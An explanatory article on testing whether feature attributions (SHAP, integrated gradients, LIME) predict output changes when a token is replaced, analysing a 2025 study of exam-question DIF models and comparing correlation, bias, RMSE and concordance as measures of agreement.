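# Token replacement as a test of whether feature attributions predict changes in model output

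## What an attribution value says about a token

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as each word in a sentence, a signed number for its contribution to that output. People often treat this number as a forecast of roughly how much lower the output would be without that word. The token replacement test checks the forecast by replacing the word, running the model again and comparing the change in output with the number. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) applies this test to models that predict differential item functioning (DIF) from the wording of exam questions. A question shows DIF when it favours one group of students over another group of equal ability.

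### Tokens, outputs and the additive explanation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model may treat "unhelpful" as a single token, while another splits it into "un" and "helpful". The models discussed here take a string of tokens and return either a single score or a probability for each of several classes. For example, a sentiment classifier might return 0.92 for "positive" and 0.08 for "negative". When there are several classes, a token has a separate attribution for each, because a word that raises the probability of one class must lower that of another.

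Many explanation methods share a form that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named additive feature attribution. Represent the text by a row of switches z′, one per token, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The explanation g is then a linear function of the switches:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σₜ φₜ z′ₜ

The number φₜ is the attribution of token t, and φ₀ is the base value, the output that the method assumes when every token is absent.

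Suppose a classifier gives the review "The soup was very good" a 0.92 probability of being positive, and the base value is 0.50. An explanation might assign 0.02 to "soup", 0.06 to "very", 0.34 to "good" and 0 to "The" and "was". With all the switches at 1, g is 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.34 = 0.92, which is the prediction. At the actual input, the base value and the attributions sum to the model's output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and other writers call completeness.

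### How SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME arrive at the values

The equation does not specify how to find the φ values. To find them, a method needs a stand-in for the text without a given token, because most models cannot accept a gap in their input. This stand-in is called the reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive method needs a reference, whether or not its users state it.

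SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method, borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the joint payoff of a game among its players, and SHAP treats tokens as the players. Start with every token absent. Add the tokens one at a time, in some order, and record how far the output moves as each arrives. A token's Shapley value is the average of its recorded movements over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output with only the tokens in the set S present, and M is the number of tokens, then

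φₜ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out t. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the tokens in S arrive before t.

The soup review illustrates the arithmetic if we assume that "The" and "was" never change the output and that "soup" always adds 0.02. With those three tokens present, the output depends on the other two as follows.

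| "very" | "good" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.52 |
| present | absent | 0.54 |
| absent | present | 0.82 |
| present | present | 0.92 |

If "very" is added before "good", it raises the prediction by 0.02, and "good" then raises it by 0.38. If "good" is added first, it raises the prediction by 0.30, and "very" raises it by 0.10. Both orders are equally likely, so the average contributions are 0.06 for "very" and 0.34 for "good". These averages satisfy local accuracy because the contributions in every order sum to the difference between the full prediction and the base value.

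Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy and two other properties. One is that a feature missing from the input gets zero. The other is that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever else is present, its attribution does not fall. The proof takes the value function v as fixed, but v depends on the reference. They define v(S) as the model's expected output given the tokens in S. For text, the SHAP software's documentation describes a simpler substitute, which masks the absent tokens and lets the user set the mask token.

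Calculating Shapley values exactly quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer, because M tokens have 2^M subsets, which is more than a million for twenty tokens. Maeda and Lu therefore used SHAP's partition option. According to the SHAP documentation, this option arranges features in a hierarchy of groups and computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that takes the groups into account. Owen and Shapley values are the same for a linear model.

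Integrated gradients works from inside the network. A token enters a network as an embedding, a list of numbers, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a list of zeros as the reference for text. The method moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the real input x and accumulates the gradient, the rate at which the output F changes with each number:

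φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference, so local accuracy holds here too, up to the approximation error. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that an all-zero input corresponds to no valid text, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

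LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) is the most direct of these methods. It deletes random selections of words from the text, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and the explanation may use only a limited number of words. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. A word is "absent" when it is missing from the bag of words, the unordered collection that represents the text. Because LIME fits the linear model to many copies at once, the linear model may not match the actual prediction for the original text. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

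Changing the reference can change every feature's attribution value. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each feature from the reference (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ from the reference (1, 0). Both results are correct, because the first divides up the difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0) and the second divides up the difference between f(1, 1) and f(1, 0). An attribution is therefore incomplete unless its reference is stated.

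### The regression-coefficient reading

Maeda and Lu describe token attributions as "similar to regression slopes", where a value of 0.1 means that the token contributes 0.1 to the prediction. If so, removing that token should lower the prediction by about 0.1, and removing a token with a value of −0.1 should raise it by about 0.1. The common display of attributions as coloured text reflects the same idea. According to an older SHAP documentation page, red passages increase the model's output "when they are included" and blue ones decrease it.

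In a linear model, a word's attribution can correctly be read as the amount the output would fall if the word were removed. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If the feature is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, and the reference is the word's absence, that difference is 1 for a word in the text. The attribution then equals the coefficient, which is exactly how much the output falls when the word is removed.

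An attribution read as a forecast has to be compared with the change in output in the same units. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example, a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.9988 of being positive. The attributions are in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, and the output in those units is 6.721. One phrase has an attribution of 4.179. As a forecast, this means that the log-odds would fall to 2.542 without the phrase, which is still a probability of about 0.93.

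When a model f is not linear, a token's attribution need not equal the fall in the model's output when that token is removed. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the output for the full text, so g and f agree when every switch is at 1, but they can differ once a token is removed. Switching off token t lowers g by exactly φₜ, because g is linear, while f can change by a different amount. In the soup review, removing "very" lowers g by its attribution of 0.06, to 0.86, but lowers the model's output by 0.10, to 0.82. Removing "good" lowers the output by 0.38, although its attribution is 0.34. These differences are not errors in the Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many partial sentences. Removal measures the effect in the complete sentence, and the two can differ when a token's effect depends on the other tokens.

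Local accuracy constrains individual values very little, because it is a single equation with as many unknowns as there are tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy it but give different answers. The model returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each. They regard the choice between the two methods as somewhat subjective. Setting either number to 0 lowers the output by 1, so neither method's values correctly predict both effects. The two effects total 2, but local accuracy requires the attributions to total 1, so no set of values could satisfy local accuracy and predict both effects correctly.

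Worse mismatches are possible. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) constructs a model with two features, each 0 or 1. When feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1. When feature 1 equals 0, the output is 1.5 if feature 2 equals 1 and −0.5 if it equals 0. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the base value is the average of the four outputs, 0.75. Fixing feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, and fixing it after feature 2 lowers the expected output by 0.25, so its SHAP value is 0. Feature 2 gets 0.25, which brings the total to 1, as local accuracy requires. Yet changing feature 2 alone leaves the output at 1, while changing feature 1 alone raises it to 1.5, so the only feature that affects the output on its own has an attribution of zero. Létoffé and colleagues blame SHAP's choice of v and favour a different one. One could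 equally blame the interpretation, since SHAP values are not defined as predictions of what a single change will do.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and a linearity condition, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the attributions may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when a feature changes near the input. A positive value does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the feature has no influence. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that drew the second inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio for survival.

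The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee for every model in the class, but a particular trained classifier may behave much better than the worst. Its formal statement also concerns continuous features and changes that stay within a neighbourhood of the input, with at least part of the reference outside that neighbourhood, whereas replacing a token is a discrete change. The theorem therefore does not show that the coefficient reading is wrong for a given text model, only that the reading needs evidence from that model. To get this evidence, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding precisely what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

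### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, how convincing people find it. A test that only runs the model on altered text cannot reveal that reasoning process, but it can measure how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour on a given input.

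An explanation can persuade readers without reflecting what the model relies on, and the reverse also happens. An explanation that ranks "good" as the most important word in the soup review will persuade nearly anyone, even if the model is relying on the full stop. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and the explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, so a reviewer who judged explanations by whether they made sense would have rejected this one. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism", so the explanation very probably reflected what the model was doing.

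Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They conclude that human opinion of an explanation should not be used to measure its faithfulness, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached its decision.

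They also object to treating faithfulness as a property that a method either has or lacks. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always differ from the model on some input, and a counterexample is easy to find. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs.

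## How the test is run and what the 2025 study found

In outline, the token replacement test has six steps.

1. Choose a model output to check, such as a predicted score or the probability of one class.
2. Compute the attribution φ of every token in every text.
3. In each text, find the token with the highest φ. To check the tokens that pull the output the other way, find the token with the lowest φ, and keep the two sets of results apart.
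4. Replace that one token with [UNK], which a language model's vocabulary reserves for unknown words, and leave the rest of the text alone.
5. Run the model on the altered text and record the output change, Δ = original prediction − new prediction.
6. Compare Δ with φ across all the texts, using their correlation r, the bias (the mean of Δ − φ) and the RMSE (the square root of the mean of (Δ − φ)²).

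In the soup review, the token with the highest attribution is "good", with φ = 0.34. If [UNK] affects the classifier the same way as leaving the word out, Δ is 0.38, and the replacement error Δ − φ is 0.04. One review gives only one pair, (0.34, 0.38), so the test needs many texts.

In a text of 200 tokens, the test checks at most two attributions, one in each direction. The tested tokens are the ones that stand out most in a coloured display and that a question writer would think of changing first. Maeda and Lu hoped that developers could revise questions this way, by replacing a few words, but they caution that a word's association with DIF need not be causal.

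### The exam questions and the two models

The questions came from state assessments in English language arts and mathematics for grades 3 to 11. Maeda and Lu had gender data for 42,176 of them, with an average of 1,323 female and 1,372 male students per question. Each question has a DIF value, which is positive if the question favours female students and negative if it favours male students. The values have a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.52. A value below −1 or above 1 may be a reason to review the question.

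Maeda and Lu fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, meaning they took this pretrained language model and trained it further, to predict DIF from a question's wording. They used about 80% of the questions for training, 10% for validation, and the remaining 10% for evaluation. If they ran the replacement test on the same held-out data as their other evaluations, each correlation in it is based on roughly 4,200 questions.

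The 2025 study built two kinds of model. The continuous model returns one number, Ŷ, the predicted DIF. The categorical model returns three probabilities: P̂₁ that the question favours male students, P̂₂ that it has no DIF, and P̂₃ that it favours female students. Most questions have no DIF, while about 4% favour male students and about 5% favour female students.

One question asks what readers can infer about a narrator's feelings towards new travelling companions. Its observed DIF was 1.04, and the categorical model gave it a 0.71 probability of favouring female students and 0.00 of favouring male students. Across the test data, "narrator", "inference" and "feelings" were among the ten tokens that most favoured female students, while "growth", "decay" and "rounded" were among the ten that most favoured male students. If "narrator" had the highest attribution in this question, the test would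 replace it with [UNK] and measure how far the 0.71 probability fell.

Maeda and Lu fine-tuned each kind of model twice, with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. The attributions from the two seeds correlated at only 0.66 for the continuous model and 0.60 for the categorical one. The replacement test used one seed of each kind, so it might have given different results with the other seed. Both sets of attributions could still be faithful, because different seeds produce different models and each explanation may fit its own model well. Maeda and Lu went on to average the two categorical models, and applied that average to eight comparisons between groups of students, including gender. The replacement results come from one gender model rather than the averaged model they recommend.

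### How SHAP calculated the attributions

Maeda and Lu used SHAP's partition option with the setting fixed_context=1, which makes φ resemble Δ from the start. The option uses a tree that splits the whole text into two groups, then keeps splitting each group until only single tokens remain. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* calls the values for such nested groups recursive Owen values, or Winter values.

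By default, the software measures a group's effect both with and without the neighbouring group from the same split, and averages the results. With fixed_context=1, it measures the effect only with the neighbouring group present. At the bottom of the tree, this means comparing the full text with the text minus one token. The code in SHAP's *_partition.py* then amounts to this formula:

φₜ = [ f(all) − f(all but t) ] − Σ_G I_G / |G|

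Here f is the model's output, and the sum runs over every group G of two or more tokens that contains t. |G| is the number of tokens in the group. If L and R are the two parts into which G splits, the interaction between them is

I_G = f(all) − f(all but L) − f(all but R) + f(all but G)

The bracket in the formula for φₜ is the single-token effect, which the replacement test is meant to measure. The rest of the formula is a correction that gives the attributions local accuracy. For each group, it subtracts an equal share of the interaction from every token.

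In the soup review, "very" and "good" have single-token effects of 0.10 and 0.38, and their interaction is 0.92 − 0.82 − 0.54 + 0.52 = 0.08. If the tree pairs them, the method subtracts half of the interaction from each effect, which leaves 0.06 and 0.34, the same as the Shapley values. If the tree instead separates "good" from the other four words at the first split, the method divides the interaction equally among all five tokens and subtracts 0.016 from each. The attribution of "good" is then 0.364, and "The" gets −0.016 even though it never affects the output. In a question of 200 tokens, the method subtracts only 1/200 of an interaction at the first split from each token, but the correction can be large for a token that interacts strongly with its immediate neighbours.

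If the replacement test and SHAP used the same token to stand in for a missing one, Δ would equal the bracket, and the replacement error would be the sum of the interaction shares. The test would then repeat a model run that SHAP had already made. But the test uses [UNK], while SHAP by default uses the tokenizer's own mask token, so the two runs can differ. A high correlation is still less surprising, and a low one harder to explain, than it would be for attributions averaged over many partial texts.

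Setting fixed_context=1 also greatly reduces computation. According to SHAP, the full partition calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced. For 512 tokens, the most that Maeda and Lu's models could take, that is roughly 260,000 model runs. With fixed_context=1, each split requires two runs, so 512 tokens require about 1,000.

Even that exceeds the default budget in SHAP, which is 500 runs per text, enough for about 250 tokens. When the budget runs out, the tokens in each unsplit group share the group's effect equally. If Maeda and Lu kept the default, some tokens in their longer questions were given an equal share of a whole phrase's effect instead of their own attribution. The software splits the groups with the largest effects first, so this is less likely to have happened to the most extreme tokens, which the test replaces.

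### Merging three attributions into one

In the categorical model, each token has three attributions: φₜ₁ for the male-favouring class, φₜ₂ for no DIF and φₜ₃ for the female-favouring class. They sum to zero, because the three probabilities always sum to one. Maeda and Lu merged them into a single value, which can be written as

φₜ = −max(φₜ₁, 0) + max(φₜ₃, 0)

A negative φₜ then favours male students and a positive one favours female students, as in the continuous model. They left out φₜ₂ because it tended to capture noise in the DIF data. They also ignored negative values of φₜ₁ and φₜ₃, reasoning that a token that lowers one class's probability must raise another's, which the other attributions already reflect.

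The merged value depends on which of the two attributions are positive.

| φₜ₁ (favours male students) | φₜ₃ (favours female students) | Merged φₜ |
|---|---|---|
| positive | zero or negative | −φₜ₁ |
| zero or negative | positive | φₜ₃ |
| positive | positive | φₜ₃ − φₜ₁ |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 |

A token with φₜ₁ = 0.03 and φₜ₃ = −0.01 gets a merged value of −0.03. A token that raises only the probability of no DIF gets a merged value of zero, however strong its effect.

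### The expected signs

For the categorical model, Maeda and Lu measured the change in P̂₁ after replacing the token with the lowest merged φ, and the change in P̂₃ after replacing the token with the highest. For the continuous model, they replaced the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tokens separately and measured the change in Ŷ each time. If the attributions predicted these changes perfectly, the four cases would look like this.

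| Model | Token replaced | Output measured | Sign of φ | Sign of Δ | Perfect forecast | Expected sign of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | lowest φ, favouring male students | Ŷ | − | − | Δ = φ | + |
| Continuous | highest φ, favouring female students | Ŷ | + | + | Δ = φ | + |
| Categorical | lowest φ, favouring male students | P̂₁ | − | + | Δ = −φ | − |
| Categorical | highest φ, favouring female students | P̂₃ | + | + | Δ = φ | + |

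In the continuous model, φ and Δ both refer to Ŷ. Replacing a token that favours male students should raise Ŷ, because the token was lowering it. Δ is the original prediction minus the new one, so it is negative, like φ. Replacing a token that favours female students should lower Ŷ, so Δ is positive, like φ. In both cases Δ should equal φ, so the correlation should be positive.

The categorical model behaves the same way for tokens that favour female students, because the merged φ equals φₜ₃ unless φₜ₁ is also positive, and φₜ₃ measures the token's effect on P̂₃. A token that favours male students raises P̂₁ by φₜ₁, so replacing it should lower P̂₁ by the same amount, which makes Δ positive. But merging reverses the sign of the attribution, so the merged φ is −φₜ₁. If three questions had merged values of −0.01, −0.02 and −0.06 and the attributions predicted the output changes perfectly, Δ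 would be 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. The correlation would be −1 because Δ rises as φ falls.

### The results

Maeda and Lu report the following results.

| Model | Token replaced | r | RMSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | favouring male students | 0.28 | 0.102 | 0.063 |
| Continuous | favouring female students | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Categorical | favouring male students | 0.71 in magnitude (negative expected) | 0.026 | 0.010 |
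| Categorical | favouring female students | 0.95 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

The 0.71 correlation is probably negative, because Maeda and Lu say in a note to their table that they expect a negative correlation in this case alone, and they count the result in the categorical model's favour. A correlation of −0.71 would be a fairly good result, since it would mean that replacing tokens with stronger attributions tended to lower P̂₁ by more. If the correlation were positive, replacing those tokens would have tended to lower P̂₁ by less or to raise it, which would be a very bad result.

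For tokens favouring female students, the attributions predicted the output changes well in both models, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.95, but somewhat underestimated the size of the changes on average. Replacing the token lowered the predicted DIF by 0.028 more than its attribution in the continuous model, and lowered P̂₃ by 0.003 more in the categorical model.

The continuous model did much worse on tokens favouring male students. The correlation was only 0.28, so the size of the attribution was a poor guide to the size of the change. Because φ is negative for these tokens, a bias of 0.063 means that replacing one raised the predicted DIF by 0.063 less than the attribution implied, or even lowered it. On average, the attributions overstated the effect of male-favouring tokens and understated that of female-favouring ones. Both errors could arise if inserting [UNK] lowers Ŷ regardless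 of the word it replaces, since Δ would then be too high in both cases.

A constant shift would not explain the low correlation, since it leaves a correlation unchanged. With fixed_context=1, φ already contains the single-token effect, so the scatter must come from interactions, from phrases that SHAP did not split, or from differences between [UNK] and the mask token that vary from question to question. The published figures do not separate these causes. Maeda and Lu suspect that their models, especially the continuous one, respond to irrelevant text. But a faithful attribution should reflect any such response, and the replacement test should confirm it.

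The categorical model also did worse on tokens favouring male students, and the limited range of P̂₁ may have contributed. A probability cannot fall below zero, so Δ cannot exceed the original P̂₁. In the question about the travelling companions, P̂₁ was already 0.00, so no replacement could lower it noticeably. In the averaged categorical model, P̂₁ and P̂₃ both average 0.04, but P̂₁ varies less between questions (a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for P̂₃), which leaves less variation for the attributions to predict. The lower limit cannot fully explain the gap, because the continuous model has no such limit and showed an even larger gap.

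Maeda and Lu conclude from the correlations that attributions from the categorical model predict output changes better. RMSE and bias cannot be compared directly because Ŷ and the probabilities are on different scales. Dividing each RMSE by the standard deviation of all the model's token attributions, about 0.02 for the continuous models and 0.003 to 0.004 for the categorical ones, roughly adjusts for this. For tokens favouring female students, the RMSE is then about three times the standard deviation in both models, which gives the categorical model no advantage. This comparison is probably unfair to the categorical model, because its attributions include more extreme values relative to their standard deviation. A better divisor would be the average size of φ among the replaced tokens, which the results table does not include.

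The study's other measures of quality do not test whether replacing a token changes the output by φ. Maeda and Lu suggest that models that predict DIF better will also have more accurate attributions. Their four models predicted DIF about equally well, accounting for 31% to 33% of its variance, but the replacement correlations ranged in size from 0.28 to 0.95. Maeda and Lu also correlated the attributions with the questions' observed DIF, and found 0.20 for the averaged categorical model and 0.09 for the averaged continuous one. These correlations depend on the exam data as well as the model, so attributions could describe the model perfectly and still correlate weakly with observed DIF. They also use "bias" to mean the average attribution in the 100 questions with DIF closest to zero, which was always within 0.0002 of zero.

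### The sign-flip problem

The reversed sign does little harm to the correlation, since a reader who knows to expect a negative value can interpret it. It does more damage to the bias and the RMSE, which depend on the difference Δ − φ. Maeda and Lu define bias as the mean of the prediction change minus the attribution. For male-favouring tokens in the categorical model, a perfect forecast has Δ = |φ|, while φ itself is −|φ|. Therefore

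Δ − φ = |φ| − (−|φ|) = 2|φ|

and the bias is twice the mean of |φ|. In the three questions with merged values of −0.01, −0.02 and −0.06, the mean of |φ| is 0.03, so perfect attributions would get a bias of 0.06. The RMSE doubles in the same way, to twice the root mean square of φ.

Without a sign flip, bad attributions score better than accurate ones. If replacing the token had no effect, the error would be |φ|, half the error of a perfect forecast. The error would be zero only if Δ equalled φ, meaning that replacing a token that supposedly favours male students made the male-favouring class more likely.

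Reversing the sign of φ before calculating anything fixes this. A perfect attribution then gives a correlation of 1 and a bias and RMSE of zero, as in the other three cases. Maeda and Lu do not say whether they reversed the sign for the bias and RMSE. They expected a negative correlation, which shows that they used the unflipped φ for the correlation, and they may well have used it for the other two measures as well.

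The meaning of the reported bias of 0.010 depends on whether the sign of φ was flipped. If it was, replacing the token lowered P̂₁ by an average of 0.010 more than the attribution predicted. If it was not, 0.010 is the mean of Δ plus the mean of |φ|. Perfect attributions with an average size of 0.005 would then produce that figure, but so would attributions that averaged 0.008 when the real changes averaged 0.002, a fourfold overstatement. The RMSE of 0.026 is also ambiguous, because perfect but unflipped attributions with a root mean square of 0.013 would produce it. Unless someone recalculates both figures from the original data, readers cannot tell from them whether the attributions were too large or too small.

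### When the merged value describes a different quantity

Flipping the sign does not fully fix the comparison, because the merged φ is not always the attribution for the probability that the test measures. The two differ when a token raises the probabilities of both DIF classes and lowers the probability of no DIF. For example, a word might be common in questions that favour one gender or the other without indicating which.

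For example, a token might have φₜ₁ = 0.03, φₜ₂ = −0.04 and φₜ₃ = 0.01, which gives a merged value of 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02. If the attribution for the male-favouring class is exactly right, replacing the token lowers P̂₁ by 0.03. The flipped merged value predicts a fall of only 0.02, so the test records an error of 0.01 even though the SHAP attribution was correct.

These errors always have the same sign. For a male-favouring token, a perfect class attribution gives Δ = φₜ₁, but the flipped merged value is φₜ₁ − φₜ₃ when φₜ₃ is positive, so the recorded error is φₜ₃. For a female-favouring token with a positive φₜ₁, the error is φₜ₁. Merging therefore raises the bias in both cases and may account for some of the reported 0.003 and 0.010.

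Merging can also change which token the test replaces. Suppose the first token has φₜ₁ = 0.05 and φₜ₃ = 0.03, and the second has φₜ₁ = 0.03 and φₜ₃ = −0.01. Their merged values are −0.02 and −0.03. The test replaces the second token because its merged value is lower, although the first has the larger attribution for the male-favouring class.

It is unclear how often this happened. Across all tokens, φₜ₁ and φₜ₃ had a correlation of only −0.05, so a token that raised one of the two probabilities did not reliably lower the other. The merged φ also correlated much less strongly with φₜ₁ (−0.46) than with φₜ₃ (0.75). But these figures cover every token, and most tokens have attributions near zero. Choosing the most extreme merged value favours tokens that point clearly in one direction, and for these the merged value and the class attribution agree apart from the sign. The mismatch is therefore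 probably smaller among the replaced tokens than among all tokens.

Comparing the change in P̂₁ with φₜ₁, and the change in P̂₃ with φₜ₃, would avoid both the mismatch and the sign flip. The test could also choose tokens by these class attributions, and the merged value could still be used to colour the text.

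## What correlation, bias and RMSE each measure

Running the replacement test on n texts gives an attribution φᵢ and an output change Δᵢ for each text i. Correlation, bias and RMSE each summarize these n pairs as one number, and attributions can do well on one measure but badly on another. The formulas below assume that φ and Δ refer to the same output, and that φ is signed so that a perfect forecast would give φᵢ = Δᵢ for every text.

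### The formulas

Let φ̄ and Δ̄ be the averages of the attributions and the output changes, and let eᵢ = Δᵢ − φᵢ be the replacement error. Then

r = Σ(φᵢ − φ̄)(Δᵢ − Δ̄) / √[ Σ(φᵢ − φ̄)² × Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)² ]

bias = (1/n) Σ eᵢ = Δ̄ − φ̄

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ eᵢ² ]

The correlation r measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, regardless of the line's slope or intercept. Bias is the average error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The RMSE squares each error before averaging, which prevents cancellation and gives large errors extra weight. One error of 0.10 adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred errors of 0.01.

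The square of the RMSE is the mean squared error, or MSE. To see how it relates to bias, write each error as the average error plus a deviation from it, eᵢ = bias + (eᵢ − bias). Squaring and averaging gives

MSE = bias² + 2 × bias × (1/n) Σ(eᵢ − bias) + (1/n) Σ(eᵢ − bias)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The last term is the variance of the error, so

MSE = bias² + variance of the error

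A reader can therefore calculate the standard deviation of the error from a published RMSE and bias, as √(RMSE² − bias²). This is the RMSE that would remain after adding the bias to every attribution as a correction.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, derived the same split for predictions of quantities such as national income. They also define the error as the outcome minus the prediction. They then split the variance in two by fitting a straight line, Δ = a + bφ in the present notation. If s_φ and s_Δ are the standard deviations of φ and Δ, the full split is

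MSE = bias² + (1 − b)² s_φ² + (1 − r²) s_Δ²

The term with b comes from the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, a token whose attribution is 0.01 higher has an output change that is 0.01 higher on average. With a slope below 1, the attributions exaggerate the differences between tokens. The term with r comes from the scatter of the points around the line, which changing the slope or intercept cannot remove.

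### A perfect correlation with effects half the predicted size

Suppose we replace one token in each of five texts, and those tokens have attributions of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. The table shows three possible sets of output changes.

| Case | Δ in the five texts | r | Bias | RMSE | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.030 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
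| Shifted | 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 | 1.00 | −0.030 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Scattered | 0.14, 0.04, 0.06, 0.00, 0.06 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

In the halved case, every attribution is twice the real effect, yet the correlation is perfect, so someone who saw only r = 1 would miss the error. The errors are −0.05, −0.04, −0.03, −0.02 and −0.01. Their average, the bias, is −0.03. The average of their squares is 0.0011, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is 0.033.

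In the shifted case, every output change is 0.03 lower than the attribution. The correlation and bias are the same as in the halved case, and the RMSE is nearly the same, although the errors follow a different pattern. Halving leaves every effect in the predicted direction, but the shift reverses the effect of the weakest token, because a constant shift is proportionally largest for weak attributions.

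The slope distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.5 when the effects are halved and 1 when they are shifted. In the halved case, Mincer and Zarnowitz's formula splits the MSE of 0.0011 into 0.0009 from the bias and 0.0002 from the slope. In the shifted case, the whole MSE of 0.0009 comes from the bias. Multiplying by 0.5 corrects the halved case, and subtracting 0.03 corrects the shifted one.

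The scattered case has no bias and a slope of exactly 1, so neither correction would help. It has the lowest correlation of the three, even though only its attributions are right on average at every level.

### Correlation and agreement

The same problem arose in medicine, where doctors often tested whether a new instrument could replace an old one by measuring the same patients with both and reporting the correlation. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) objected that correlation does not measure agreement. For example, skinfold calipers measure a double layer of fat. Halving each reading to get the thickness of one layer gives numbers that correlate perfectly with the originals but never agree with them.

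Bland and Altman had 17 people blow into two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation between the two meters' readings was 0.94. The average difference, or bias, was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8. Bland and Altman summarise such data with limits of agreement, which are the bias plus or minus about two standard deviations of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall within these limits. For the two meters, the limits were −79.7 and 75.5 litres per minute, too wide for clinical use.

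Economic forecasts can fail in the opposite way, with little scatter and a large bias. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined one set of predictions of American consumer spending from 1953 to 1963. A straight line fitted to the predictions accounted for 99.5% of the variance in actual spending. But the predictions themselves were too low by an average of $8.8 billion, and this bias made up 76% of their MSE. The correlation was high mainly because spending and the predictions both rose over the decade.

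Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a measure that equals 1 only if the two sets of numbers are identical. For the replacement test it is

ρ_c = 2 r s_φ s_Δ / [ s_φ² + s_Δ² + (Δ̄ − φ̄)² ]

The numerator shrinks as the scatter grows. The denominator grows, relative to the numerator, if the averages differ or if one set of numbers varies more than the other. The coefficient is 0.42 in the halved case, 0.64 in the shifted case and 0.56 in the scattered case. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping*, prove that it also equals

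ρ_c = 2c / (MSE + 2c), where c = r s_φ s_Δ

They point out that a lower MSE does not guarantee a higher concordance. In the examples, the scattered case has a higher MSE than the halved case but also a higher concordance, because its φ and Δ vary together more strongly.

Lin's coefficient is a better summary than r for this test, because reading an attribution as a coefficient implies Δ = φ, not just a linear relationship between the two. But Lin's coefficient alone can't show whether a poor score comes from a shift, a wrong slope or scatter. Like r, it also rises when the attributions cover a wider range, even if the errors stay the same size.

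### Comparing errors on different scales

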